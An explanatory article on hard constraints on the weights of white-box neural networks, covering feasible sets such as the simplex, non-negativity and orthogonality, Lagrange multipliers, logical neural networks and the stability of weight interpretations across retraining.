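# Hard weight constraints in white-box neural networks: how they keep parameters interpretable and what they cost in accuracy

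## What a white-box network is, and what a constraint on its weights does

A white-box neural network is designed so that people can read its parameters and structure directly, without a separate explanation method. One parameter might be the radius of a cylinder, and another might be the share that one detector contributes to the output. These interpretations only make sense for some values, since a radius cannot be negative and shares must add up to one. Ordinary training does not enforce these limits, so designers add constraints on the weights, which usually makes the network fit its data somewhat less well.

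### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and one more number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result becomes an input to the next layer. Even the toy network in the beginner's book *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and 10 biases, and large language models have billions.

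Training sets these numbers by reducing the loss, a single number for how far the network's predictions fall from the right answers on the training examples. With the examples fixed, the loss depends only on the weights and biases. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes it as a surface, where each location is one choice of weights and the height there is the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes at a location, one for each weight. Gradient training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, explains that in practice the training program takes the examples in batches, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch.

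Nothing in this procedure depends on what a weight means. Any values with a low loss will do.

### Why an ordinary weight has no fixed meaning

A ReLU neuron with a single input $x$, incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)$ to the next layer. If we double the incoming weight and the bias and halve the outgoing weight, the contribution becomes $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x+2)$. Both expressions equal 9 when $x=1$, and they agree for every other $x$ too, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output.

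Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, state the general rule, known as the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying any hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. The incoming weight in the example could as well be 4 or two million, so it makes no sense to ask whether 2 is a large weight. Rescaling does preserve some combinations of weights, such as the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which stays at 6.

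Rescaling is only one way to change a network's weights without changing its output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many others. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. If the activation function is tanh instead of ReLU, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves the output unchanged, so even the sign of a single weight is arbitrary.

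These freedoms cause problems for calculations that use the weights. Pal and Rai studied a standard way of estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are, which relies on the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss around them. They showed that it can give different uncertainties for two networks that make identical predictions. Their solution is to rescale every network to one agreed form, with a set balance between incoming and outgoing weights, before estimating the uncertainty. This settles which of the equivalent weights to use but doesn't explain what they stand for. To give them a known meaning, the designer has to build the network from parts whose meaning is known beforehand.

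### Networks built for direct reading

*Low-Resource White-Box Semantic Segmentation of Supporting Towers on 3D Point Clouds* (Lavado, Soares and colleagues, 2023) presents SCENE-Net, a small white-box network designed to find power-line towers in laser scans of the countryside. Its detectors are geometric shapes: a cylinder for the body of a tower, an arrow for the tower with its lines, and a negatively weighted sphere that counts against bushes and tree crowns. Training adjusts quantities such as a radius or a height, and the mixing weights that combine the detectors' outputs. Each mixing weight represents its detector's contribution to the result. SCENE-Net has 11 trainable parameters, while the conventional network used for comparison has 2,190, none of which has a geometric meaning.

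Lavado and colleagues define white-box models as ones that give an understanding of their decisions "through their architecture and parameters", and count decision trees and linear regression among them. The more common approach is post hoc explanation, in which an analyst applies a second method to a finished network to account for its outputs. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also distinguishes intrinsic interpretability, which concerns a model's design, from post hoc interpretability, which concerns the analysis of an existing model. A post hoc explanation may not match what the network computes. Lavado and colleagues point out that LIME, a popular post hoc method, can produce similar heatmaps of important pixels for a photograph of a dog and for random noise.

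A readable part built into a network may still need constraints to stay interpretable. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) cover networks with built-in explanations, also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". They warn that, without explicit constraints, a component labelled "contribution of feature 3" may pick up spurious correlations or depend on interactions with other features. Their definition therefore includes both an architecture that supplies the interpretability and constraints, suited to the domain, that enforce it.

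"White-box" also has meanings that have little to do with readable weights. In computer security, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. That system may well be a network nobody can interpret. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) similarly uses "white-box access" to mean that auditors can inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients.

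A third use of "white-box" describes networks whose layers are derived from an optimisation principle. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) derives a version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, from the aim of compressing the data and making its representation sparse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) extends this into a general method in which each layer is one step of an optimisation algorithm. The derivation makes each layer's purpose clear, but an individual trained weight need not represent a quantity such as a share or a radius.

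### Feasible sets, and two detectors with shares

The feasible set is the set of values that the weights may take. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe model fitting as an optimization problem whose objective is the prediction error, perhaps with a term for complexity, and whose constraints are requirements on the parameters, such as non-negativity.

Suppose a network like SCENE-Net has only two detectors, both already fixed, and its output is $w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the detectors' outputs. Because the detectors are fixed, nobody can double a weight and offset the change by halving its detector's output. If the designer wants to read $w_1$ and $w_2$ as shares, both must be non-negative and they must sum to 1. Boyd and Vandenberghe call a sum with such weights a convex combination.

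Suppose also that the weights that fit the training data best are $(0.9, 0.4)$, and that the loss is half the squared distance from that point:

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1-0.9)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-0.4)^2.$$

An ordinary squared-error loss takes this form, apart from a constant, if each detector's squared output averages 1 over the data and the product of the two outputs averages 0.

Gradient training on this loss goes past the feasible set. Starting from $(0,0)$, with each step half the size of the gradient, the weights move to $(0.45, 0.2)$, then $(0.675, 0.3)$, then $(0.7875, 0.35)$. Their sum passes 1 on the third step and keeps rising towards 1.3. Anyone who read the final weights as shares would credit one detector with 90% of the output and the other with 40%.

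Lavado, Soares and Micheletti (2023), in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, call a constraint hard if the model must satisfy it to be valid. They single out white-box models, whose parameters have a meaning only within specific feasible sets. A soft constraint is a preference that training may trade against accuracy. Their example is the common practice of adding the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. This discourages large weights and steers training towards simpler solutions, but the sum does not have to reach zero.

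Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a solution violating the requirement is inadmissible, whatever its loss. By that standard the point $(0.9, 0.4)$ fails even though its loss is zero. They also grant that practitioners often tolerate small numerical violations, which seems right for shares, since a total of 1.0001 will mislead nobody. They don't want every preference turned into a hard constraint either, because some quantities are matters of degree. Their case for hard constraints is partly about accountability, since anyone with the weights of a finished network can check whether its shares sum to 1 within 0.001.

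Checking calls for a measure of constraint violation, a number for how far the weights lie outside the feasible set. Lavado and colleagues work out one violation $C_i$ for each of the $m$ constraints and combine them:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}|C_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For the sum constraint, $C_i$ is the sum of the weights minus 1. For non-negativity, it is the amount by which a weight falls below zero, or zero if the weight isn't negative. With $p=2$, which they consider suitable for hard constraints, the point $(0.9, 0.4)$ has a violation of 0.3. The point $(1.2, -0.1)$ breaks two constraints by 0.1 each, so its violation is about 0.14. Straight-line distance to the nearest feasible point is another reasonable measure, but it gives about 0.21 for $(0.9, 0.4)$ rather than 0.3, so violations are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

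Lavado and colleagues also report violation as a fraction of its value before training. This helps compare networks of different sizes, but it can make a result look better than it is. For example, a network whose violation falls from 30 to 0.3 has a ratio of 0.01, but its shares may still add up to 130%.

### The best feasible point and its price

Since the shares must sum to 1, $w_2$ is $1-w_1$, and the loss becomes $\tfrac12(w_1-0.9)^2+\tfrac12(0.6-w_1)^2$. This is smallest at $w_1=0.75$, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, so the best feasible point is $(0.75, 0.25)$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(0.15^2+0.15^2)=0.0225$. Dividing $(0.9, 0.4)$ by its total also gives valid shares, about $(0.69, 0.31)$, but with a higher loss of about 0.0258.

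A second route to the same answer shows what the constraint costs at the margin. Add to the loss a term that charges for any excess over a total of 1, at a price $\nu$ per unit:

$$L(w_1,w_2)+\nu\,(w_1+w_2-1).$$

At the minimum of this expression, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so $w_1=0.9-\nu$ and $w_2=0.4-\nu$. Their sum, $1.3-2\nu$, equals 1 when $\nu=0.15$. This value of $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the sum constraint. Each weight's non-negativity constraint also has a multiplier, but both are zero here because both weights are positive. If the best fit had been $(1.4, 0.1)$ instead, the best feasible point would be $(1, 0)$, and the multiplier for the second weight's non-negativity constraint would be 0.3.

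The multiplier equals the loss saved per unit of relaxation, so long as the relaxation is small. Changing the required total shows how far the estimate can stretch:

| Required total | Best weights | Loss | Actual change in loss | Change implied by the price of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.0400 | +0.0175 | +0.0150 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | (0.755, 0.255) | 0.0210 | −0.001475 | −0.0015 |
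| 1.1 | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.0100 | −0.0125 | −0.0150 |
| 1.3 | (0.90, 0.40) | 0 | −0.0225 | −0.0450 |

The estimate is nearly exact for a total of 1.01. For a total of 1.1, the estimated reduction in loss is 0.015 and the true reduction is 0.0125, because each further increase in the total reduces the loss by less than the one before. At 1.3 the weights reach their best fit, and raising the limit further doesn't reduce the loss.

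Boyd and Vandenberghe prove an inequality that shows the error always runs in the same direction. In this example, relaxing the constraint lowers the loss by at most the multiplier times the relaxation, and tightening it raises the loss by at least the multiplier times the tightening. The proof relies on strong duality, which usually holds for convex problems, roughly those with a bowl-shaped loss and a feasible set without dents or gaps. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so the inequality may fail there, although the multiplier can still describe the effect of small relaxations around a well-behaved solution.

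Even so, multipliers are useful for comparing constraints. A large multiplier means that the solution is very sensitive to that constraint, and *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses this to decide which constraints to loosen and by how much. In a white-box network, loosening a constraint may also mean losing the interpretation it protects, which the multiplier does not measure.

The multiplier also doesn't measure lost accuracy. Suppose the two-detector network reports a tower whenever its output exceeds 0.5. If the first detector outputs 1 and the second 0, the best-fitting weights give 0.9 and the constrained ones 0.75, so the network reports a tower both times. If the first detector outputs only 0.6, the results are 0.54 and 0.45, and the constraint changes the answer. How often that happens depends on the data and can't be determined from a multiplier of 0.15.

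The 0.0225 increase in loss is also measured only on the training examples, whereas users care about new ones. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, explain that a flexible model can fit random quirks of its training data and then do badly on other data, while a simpler class of models tends to have a smaller gap between training error and test error. A constraint narrows the class of models, so it may raise or lower test accuracy even though it increases training loss. Testing on examples held back from training is the only way to find out which.

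## Which sets of allowed values give a weight a meaning

In the two-detector example, the designer wanted to read the weights as shares, and that reading fixed the feasible set. Other readings call for other sets. These are the common ones:

| Feasible set | Condition | What a weight then means |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | $w_i\ge 0$ | An amount of evidence that can only add |
| Simplex | $w_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i=1$ | A share |
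| Interval | $a\le\theta\le b$ | A radius, an angle or a probability |
| Orthogonal, unit-length directions | $W^\top W=I$ | Part of one axis among several separate axes |
| Integers | $w_i\in\{-5,\dots,5\}$, for example | Points on a score sheet |
| Limited connections | $w_i=0$ outside a chosen pattern, or at most $k$ non-zero weights | A connection that exists, if the weight isn't zero |

### Non-negative weights

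Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that always switch on together, with weights 5 and −4. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1. Weights of 105 and −104 give the same total, so a reader can't tell from the size of either weight how much its input matters. *Towards Better Understanding of Data* (Zurada, 2014) counts such cancellations among the reasons neural networks are hard to understand.

Non-negative weights prevent the terms in a weighted sum from cancelling each other, provided the inputs are also non-negative, as pixel brightnesses and ReLU outputs are. Every term is then at least zero, so no term can exceed the total. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and both inputs are 1, the first input contributes 0.7 to the total of 1 and the second contributes 0.3.

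The early case for the constraint came from a simpler kind of model. In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung took 2,429 photographs of faces, each with 361 pixels, and looked for 49 basis images whose mixtures would approximately reproduce them all. As a formula, this is

$$V\approx WH,$$

where each column of $V$ is a face, each column of $W$ is a basis image, and each column of $H$ holds the mixing coefficients for one face. Principal components analysis, a standard method, solves the same problem with entries of either sign. Its basis images resemble distorted whole faces, which add and subtract one another's details. When Lee and Seung allowed only non-negative entries, the basis images became mouths, noses and other pieces of a face.

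Lee and Seung did not expect this of every dataset, and thought it would likely fail for objects seen from very different viewpoints. Non-negativity alone still allowed a basis image to be scaled up and its coefficients scaled down by the same factor without changing their product, so they also made each column of $W$ sum to 1.

Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, constrained weights to be nonnegative in neural networks that classify handwritten digits and Reuters news stories, and found the constrained networks easier to interpret. Later work used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, as the first stage of a classifier. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) reports better classification than several autoencoders without the constraint.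 Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, report a "minute deterioration in classification accuracy".

That suggests that requiring non-negative weights reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on small benchmarks, but these autoencoders met the requirement only approximately because their training penalized negative weights without forbidding them. Ayinde and Zurada found that the earlier penalty, which grows with the square of a negative weight, left many weights slightly below zero. Their own penalty makes most, but not all, weights non-negative.

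Even so, the result can be quite readable. Ayinde and Zurada trained a small network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to tell the digits 1, 2 and 6 apart, then followed one image of a 2 through it. Two neurons in the first layer responded most strongly, each to a distinct part of the digit. They were most strongly connected to four neurons in the second layer, which were in turn most strongly connected to the output for 2. The network gave that output a probability of 99.62%. Because almost no weights are negative, a reader can follow the strong connections without checking whether others cancel them.

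Requiring weights to be non-negative limits the functions a network can represent. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) defines non-negative networks as ones with no negative weights but with biases of either sign. If the activation function never decreases, raising an input to such a network can never lower its output. The network therefore cannot compute even the exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, because switching on the second input after the first must lower the output from 1 to 0.

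A non-negative network can get around this by computing one score per class and picking the class with the higher score. The score for "exactly one" can be $x_1+x_2$, and the score for "none or both" can be $0.5+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. With no inputs on, the scores are 0 and 0.5. With one on they are 1 and 0.5, and with both on they are 2 and 2.5, so the higher score is always right. This fits a remark by Ayinde and Zurada that non-negative networks can separate any set of points, given suitable negative biases. But choosing the higher score amounts to subtracting one score from the other, which reintroduces cancellation. Each input now adds to both scores, so a positive weight no longer shows which class the input favours.

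Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use the same idea to split any ReLU network into two streams with non-negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. The split relies on the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$. They also trained such differences from scratch on handwritten digits, feeding one stream the image and the other its negative. The first stream picked out strokes that were present, and the second picked out missing ones. So the difference of two non-negative networks may still be easy to read as evidence for a class minus evidence against it.

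### Shares and intervals

On the simplex, amounts become shares. If training also adjusts the parts being mixed, though, the rescaling symmetry makes those shares arbitrary.

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, deal with this by fixing the scale of the parts. In their model the prediction (or a fixed transformation of it) is

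$$\mu+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,h_j(w_j^\top x),$$

where each $h_j$ is a learned curve applied to one weighted sum of the inputs. They hold every curve to an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the data, so a curve can't grow while its coefficient $\beta_j$ shrinks. Then they define the importance of a curve as $|\beta_j|$ divided by the sum of all the $|\beta_j|$. Coefficients of 3 and −1 give importances of 75% and 25%. These ratios lie on the simplex even though the coefficients themselves don't have to.

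GENEOs are maps that respect chosen symmetries and never enlarge the difference between two inputs. Restricting the mixture weights to the simplex, so that they are nonnegative and sum to one, also ensures that a mixture of GENEOs never enlarges this difference.

For some purposes, the simplex still allows too many values. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) build networks from two-input logic gates, such as AND and OR. During training, each neuron outputs a mixture of all 16 possible gates, weighted by shares. Suppose a neuron is half AND and half OR. For inputs of 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the neuron outputs 0.5, which no gate does. Yue and Jha therefore keep only the gate with the largest share once training ends. This moves each neuron to a corner of the simplex, where one share is 1 and the others are 0.

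The simplest set is an interval, but a weight can leave it without changing the detector's output. For example, if a detector uses a radius only through its square, −2 and 2 produce identical outputs, so minimizing the loss does not favor the positive value. Angles are similarly ambiguous because 10° and 370° describe the same direction. Limiting angles to at least 0° and less than 360° gives each direction a single number, so a reader can compare two detectors directly. If a radius only has to satisfy $r>0$, there is no nearest allowed value to −1, because there is no smallest positive number. Setting a minimum such as 0.01 solves this and also rules out shapes too thin to be meaningful.

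### Separate axes

In the model of Yang and colleagues, the weights $w_j$ in each sum define a direction in the space of inputs. If two directions nearly coincide, two curves describe almost the same feature and a reader can't tell which one is responsible for an effect. Yang and colleagues report that models of this type often end up with correlated or even identical directions. They prevent this by requiring

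$$W^\top W=I,$$

where each column of $W$ is one direction and $I$ is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of this equation give every direction a length of 1, and the off-diagonal entries make every pair of directions perpendicular. For example, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ both have length 1, and $0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.6=0$. If the matrix stores the directions as rows, the condition is $WW^\top=I$.

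Requiring only unit length would stop rescaling but still allow duplicate directions. Lavado and colleagues measure violations of orthogonality with $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W-I$. It equals 2 for two identical unit-length directions and 0 for two perpendicular ones.

Perpendicular axes can still be arbitrary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a target that depends only on the first input, $x_1$. A network could represent it with the directions $z_1=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, since

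$$x_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,z_2.$$

Both directions satisfy the constraint, and both involve $x_2$, which has no effect. Yang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears if at most one curve is a straight line and any quadratic curves have different coefficients on their squared terms. Without orthogonality, the corresponding theorem allows only one quadratic curve. The constraint therefore makes more models interpretable, but a reader should still check the shapes of the curves before relying on the directions.

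Combining two sets can give a weight a more specific meaning than either set alone. If two directions are perpendicular and non-negative, the products of their matching weights are all at least zero and add up to zero, so every product is zero. No input can then have a positive weight in both directions, so each input belongs to at most one feature.

### Points and connections

A score sheet assigns points to findings, such as symptoms, and its user adds up the points by hand. The weights therefore have to be whole numbers, preferably small ones. Rounding an ordinary model's weights after training can change its decisions. For example, three findings worth 1.4 each total 4.2 and pass a threshold of 4, but after rounding they total 3 and fail.

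*Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks* (Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, 1990s) uses an even smaller set. It adds two terms to the loss, one to shrink the weights and one to push the surviving weights to 1 or −1. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires when the first and second inputs are on and the third is off. Weights of 1.6, 0.7 and −0.4 with the same threshold give a clumsier rule, in which the first input must be on and, if the third is on, the second must be on too.

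The last layer in Yue and Jha's networks counts how many of a class's rules the example has triggered, with each rule worth one point or nothing. Training uses connection strengths between 0 and 1, and the finished network rounds them to 0 or 1. Yue and Jha say that converting gates and connections to discrete choices usually lowers accuracy, but by less than the drop from training data to new data. On twenty classification tasks, their networks matched or beat conventional ones.

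The weight between two neurons also has to be exactly zero to mean that they have no connection. Small weights can add up to a large effect, since a thousand weights of 0.001 on inputs of 1 contribute as much as a single weight of 1. The designer can fix in advance which weights are zero, or limit the number of non-zero weights and let training determine where they go.

Yue and Jha let training choose the two inputs of each gate. Limiting gates to two inputs makes them easier to interpret, because the number of possible gates rises from 16 with two inputs to 256 with three and 65,536 with four. Sparse transformers, language models in which most weights are zero, apply a similar limit on a far larger scale.

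Yang and colleagues can limit connections without counting them by capping the sum of the absolute weights in each direction. In a direction of length 1, the absolute weights sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if a single weight is non-zero. The sum for $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, is 1.4. A cap of 1 therefore leaves every curve with one input, and the network becomes a generalised additive model, a standard statistical model in which a reader can plot each input's effect as a single curve.

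### Logical neural networks

The simplex ties weights together through one fixed total. In a logical neural network the limits are harder to handle, because the allowed range of each weight moves with the other weights and with the bias. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, designed these networks so that every neuron stands for one element of a logical formula, such as a proposition or an AND. Values run from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. A weighted AND outputs

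$$f\Big(\beta-\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the bias and $f$ clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each input lowers the output in proportion to its weight and to how far it falls short of full truth. A truth threshold $\alpha$, above one half, settles what counts as true. Values of at least $\alpha$ are true, values of at most $1-\alpha$ are false, and anything between them is neither.

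An AND must be true when all its inputs are true. With non-negative weights, the hardest case is the one where every input is only just true, at $\alpha$. The output is then true if

$$\beta-(1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

An AND must also be false when any input is false. The hardest case here is a single input that is only just false, at $1-\alpha$, while all the others are 1. This gives one inequality for each input:

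$$\beta-\alpha w_i\ \le\ 1-\alpha.$$

Riegel and colleagues state their constraints for OR neurons as $\alpha w_i-\beta+1\ge\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i-\beta+1\le 1-\alpha$. Rearranging these gives the two inequalities above, as expected, because "x and y" is the negation of "not x or not y". When $\alpha=1$, so that only 0 counts as false and only 1 as true, the inequalities reduce to $1\le\beta\le w_i$ for every weight, which Riegel and colleagues also give.

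With $\alpha=0.9$ and two weights of 1.2, the bias must be at least 1.14 and at most 1.18. A bias of 1.16 satisfies both limits, and gives these results for several choices of weights:

| Weights | Inputs | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.92 | True |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.08 | False |
| 0.5 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.71 | Neither, but should be false |
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | True |
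| 1.4 and 1.4 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.88 | Neither, but should be true |

A first weight of 1.4 is acceptable when the second weight is 1.2, but not when the second is also 1.4. Separate fixed intervals for each weight could not describe the whole feasible set.

No bias works with the weight of 0.5. A false first input requires a bias of at most 0.55, but two true inputs require at least 0.95, even if the second weight is 0. Two weights of 1, the natural starting point, also fail because they need a bias of at least 1.1 and at most 1. Two equal weights work only if they are at least about 1.14.

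The limits tighten as the neuron gains inputs. With eight inputs, equal weights must each be at least 8. With nine, no non-negative weights satisfy the constraints, because nine inputs that each fall short of 1 by 0.1 lower the output as much as one that falls short by 0.9. An AND with a truth threshold of 0.9 can therefore have at most eight inputs, and a designer who needs more has to raise the threshold or split the formula across several neurons.

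A neuron's meaning depends as much on its bias as on its weights. With two weights of 1, a bias of 1 gives $f(x_1+x_2-1)$, which is an AND for inputs of 0 and 1. A bias of 2 gives $f(x_1+x_2)$, which is an OR, so a reader can't tell the two neurons apart from their weights alone. Riegel and colleagues advise reading the weights as absolute importance, not as shares, since they need not sum to 1.

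Riegel and colleagues point out that an existing method for linear constraints, Frank–Wolfe, could train the network within these inequalities. They also see a drawback: no weight can fall to 0, so training can never drop an irrelevant input from a formula. Their alternative avoids constrained optimisation by replacing $f$ with a "tailored activation function" made of straight segments, whose corners move as the weights change. For an AND, let $d=\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)$ be the total weighted shortfall of the inputs. The output falls in straight lines through four points:

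| Shortfall $d$ | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| $(1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i$ | $\alpha$ |
| $\alpha\max_i w_i$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| $\sum_i w_i$ | 0 |

As long as the corners stay in this order, inputs that are all true always give a true output. Riegel and colleagues write that inputs of exactly 0 and 1 always give the classical result, but their formula doesn't guarantee this when the weights are unequal. With the weights 0.5 and 1.2 again and $\alpha=0.9$, the two middle corners are at shortfalls of 0.17 and 1.08. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0.1, the shortfall is 1.08 and the output is 0.1, which is correctly false. If the first input is 0.1 and the second is 1, the shortfall is 0.45 and the output is about 0.65. Lowering the first input to exactly 0 still gives 0.61, which is neither true nor false.

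With the tailored function, an input fades out of the formula gradually as its weight falls towards 0, and training can follow the gradient all the way. But a neuron labelled AND may not act as one for its lightly weighted inputs, so a reader has to check the weights before relying on the label. Designers who want the label to hold for every input can keep the inequalities as hard constraints and train with a method such as ADMM.

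In practice, the weights may stay close to the values that strict logical behaviour requires. Riegel and colleagues trained a network on facts and rules about smoking, cancer and friendship among eight people, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1. Each neuron had a lower and an upper bound on its truth value, and a lower bound above the upper one meant that the facts and rules contradicted each other. Training removed every contradiction, mainly by relaxing the bounds on facts and rules. Strict logical behaviour would have required weights of at least 1, and most ended between 0.96 and 1. A true statement with a weight of 0.96 makes an OR 0.96 true instead of fully true, which hardly changes how a person would read the rule.

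Yue and Jha raise a different objection, that someone has to write a logical neural network's formulas by hand, which may take a lot of expertise. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the approach to learning rules from data. On standard tasks, the accuracy of the learned rules was comparable to or higher than that of other rule-learning methods.

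## Whether a weight inside its allowed set can be trusted to mean what it says

Once training has kept a weight inside its feasible set, it is tempting to conclude that people can now interpret it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The value is admissible.
2. The data determine the value, so no other admissible value fits equally well.
3. The value measures the quantity it is named after.
4. A person who reads the value can use it correctly.

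The weights of 0.9 and 0.4 in the two-detector example fail on admissibility. A hard constraint rules out such cases, but a network with zero violation can still fail in the other three ways on the list.

### Several admissible values can fit equally well

Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to $x$, and the target is also $x$. The output is $w_1x+w_2x=(w_1+w_2)x$, which fits perfectly whenever the weights sum to 1. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$ all lie on the simplex and fit equally well, so nothing in the data favours crediting the first input with 100% of the output over 20%.

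Non-negativity rules out cancelling pairs of weights such as $(101,-100)$. But the data still determine only the sum of the two weights, so a reader can justifiably report only the joint weight of the two inputs.

The final weights depend on the initial weights. Both weights have the same gradient, so every step moves them by the same amount and keeps their difference constant. Training from $(0.6,0.2)$ ends at $(0.7,0.3)$, while training from $(0.2,0.6)$ ends at $(0.3,0.7)$.

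Inputs that are only similar cause nearly the same problem. Take two inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be their average. Weights of 0.5 on both give no error, and putting all the weight on one input gives a mean squared error of only 0.005. In a small or noisy dataset, that difference may be too small to detect.

Lee and Seung's decomposition of faces raises the question on a larger scale, because training chooses both the basis images and the mixing coefficients. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved that the answer is not unique if every pixel in every image is brighter than some positive minimum. Images with two pixels are enough to see why:

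$$(5,3)=5\,(1,0)+3\,(0,1)=1.5\,(3,1)+0.5\,(1,3).$$

In the first version each basis image lights one pixel, and in the second each lights both. Both versions use only non-negative numbers and can produce every image in which neither pixel is more than three times as bright as the other. Dark pixels help to determine the parts. For example, an image of $(1,0)$ would rule out the second version, which would need a coefficient of $-1/8$ to produce it.

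Donoho and Stodden also found conditions under which the answer is unique, apart from the order and scale of the basis images:

- Every image is a non-negative mixture of parts, each of which can take several positions.
- Each part in each position lights some pixel that nothing else lights.
- The dataset contains every combination of positions.

They tried this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each of which can take four positions. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The drawings break the conditions because the torso is in every one. Since every drawing shows each limb in exactly one position, attaching the torso to all four positions of one arm reproduces the drawings exactly, as does dividing it among the limbs. The data therefore determine only the torso's total contribution, as with the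 identical inputs.

### Readings that change when the network is retrained

Few real datasets have a uniqueness theorem, but anyone can retrain a network from different random starting weights and compare the results. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, did this with P-NET, a network that predicts whether a patient's prostate cancer has spread. Each hidden neuron in P-NET stands for a gene or a biological pathway, which is a group of genes that act together. The designers allowed only connections that match known biology, so every weight satisfies its constraint.

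Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times on the data of 1,013 patients and scored the importance of each neuron with DeepLIFT, a standard attribution method. All the networks predicted about equally well. Many neurons kept similar scores, but others did not, and in two of the six layers the top neuron of the published network came second in the retrained ones. DTox, a similar network for predicting toxicity, was far less stable. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some runs nearly reversed the scores of others. Of 25 earlier models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly.

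These scores come from an attribution method applied to many weights at once, so they are only indirect evidence about any single weight. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a 2025 review, discusses the weights themselves and attributes their variation between runs to redundancy in the networks. The remedies it lists include dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and allowing only positive weights. The positive-weight constraint removes the arbitrary signs that tanh neurons can have, but it doesn't determine how weight is split between two duplicate inputs.

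A different design may help more. *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality* compares a new network with an older one, both built to predict pairs of genes whose joint loss kills cancer cells. Across three random seeds, the older network's connection weights shifted, while the new one's largely overlapped. The comparison covers only one gene pair.

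Even an interpretation that stays the same in every run may be wrong. Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, yet some neurons consistently scored higher than others because of their position in the network. They then assigned the patients' outcomes at random, so there was nothing real to learn. The scores again agreed across runs and were about as large as with the original outcomes.

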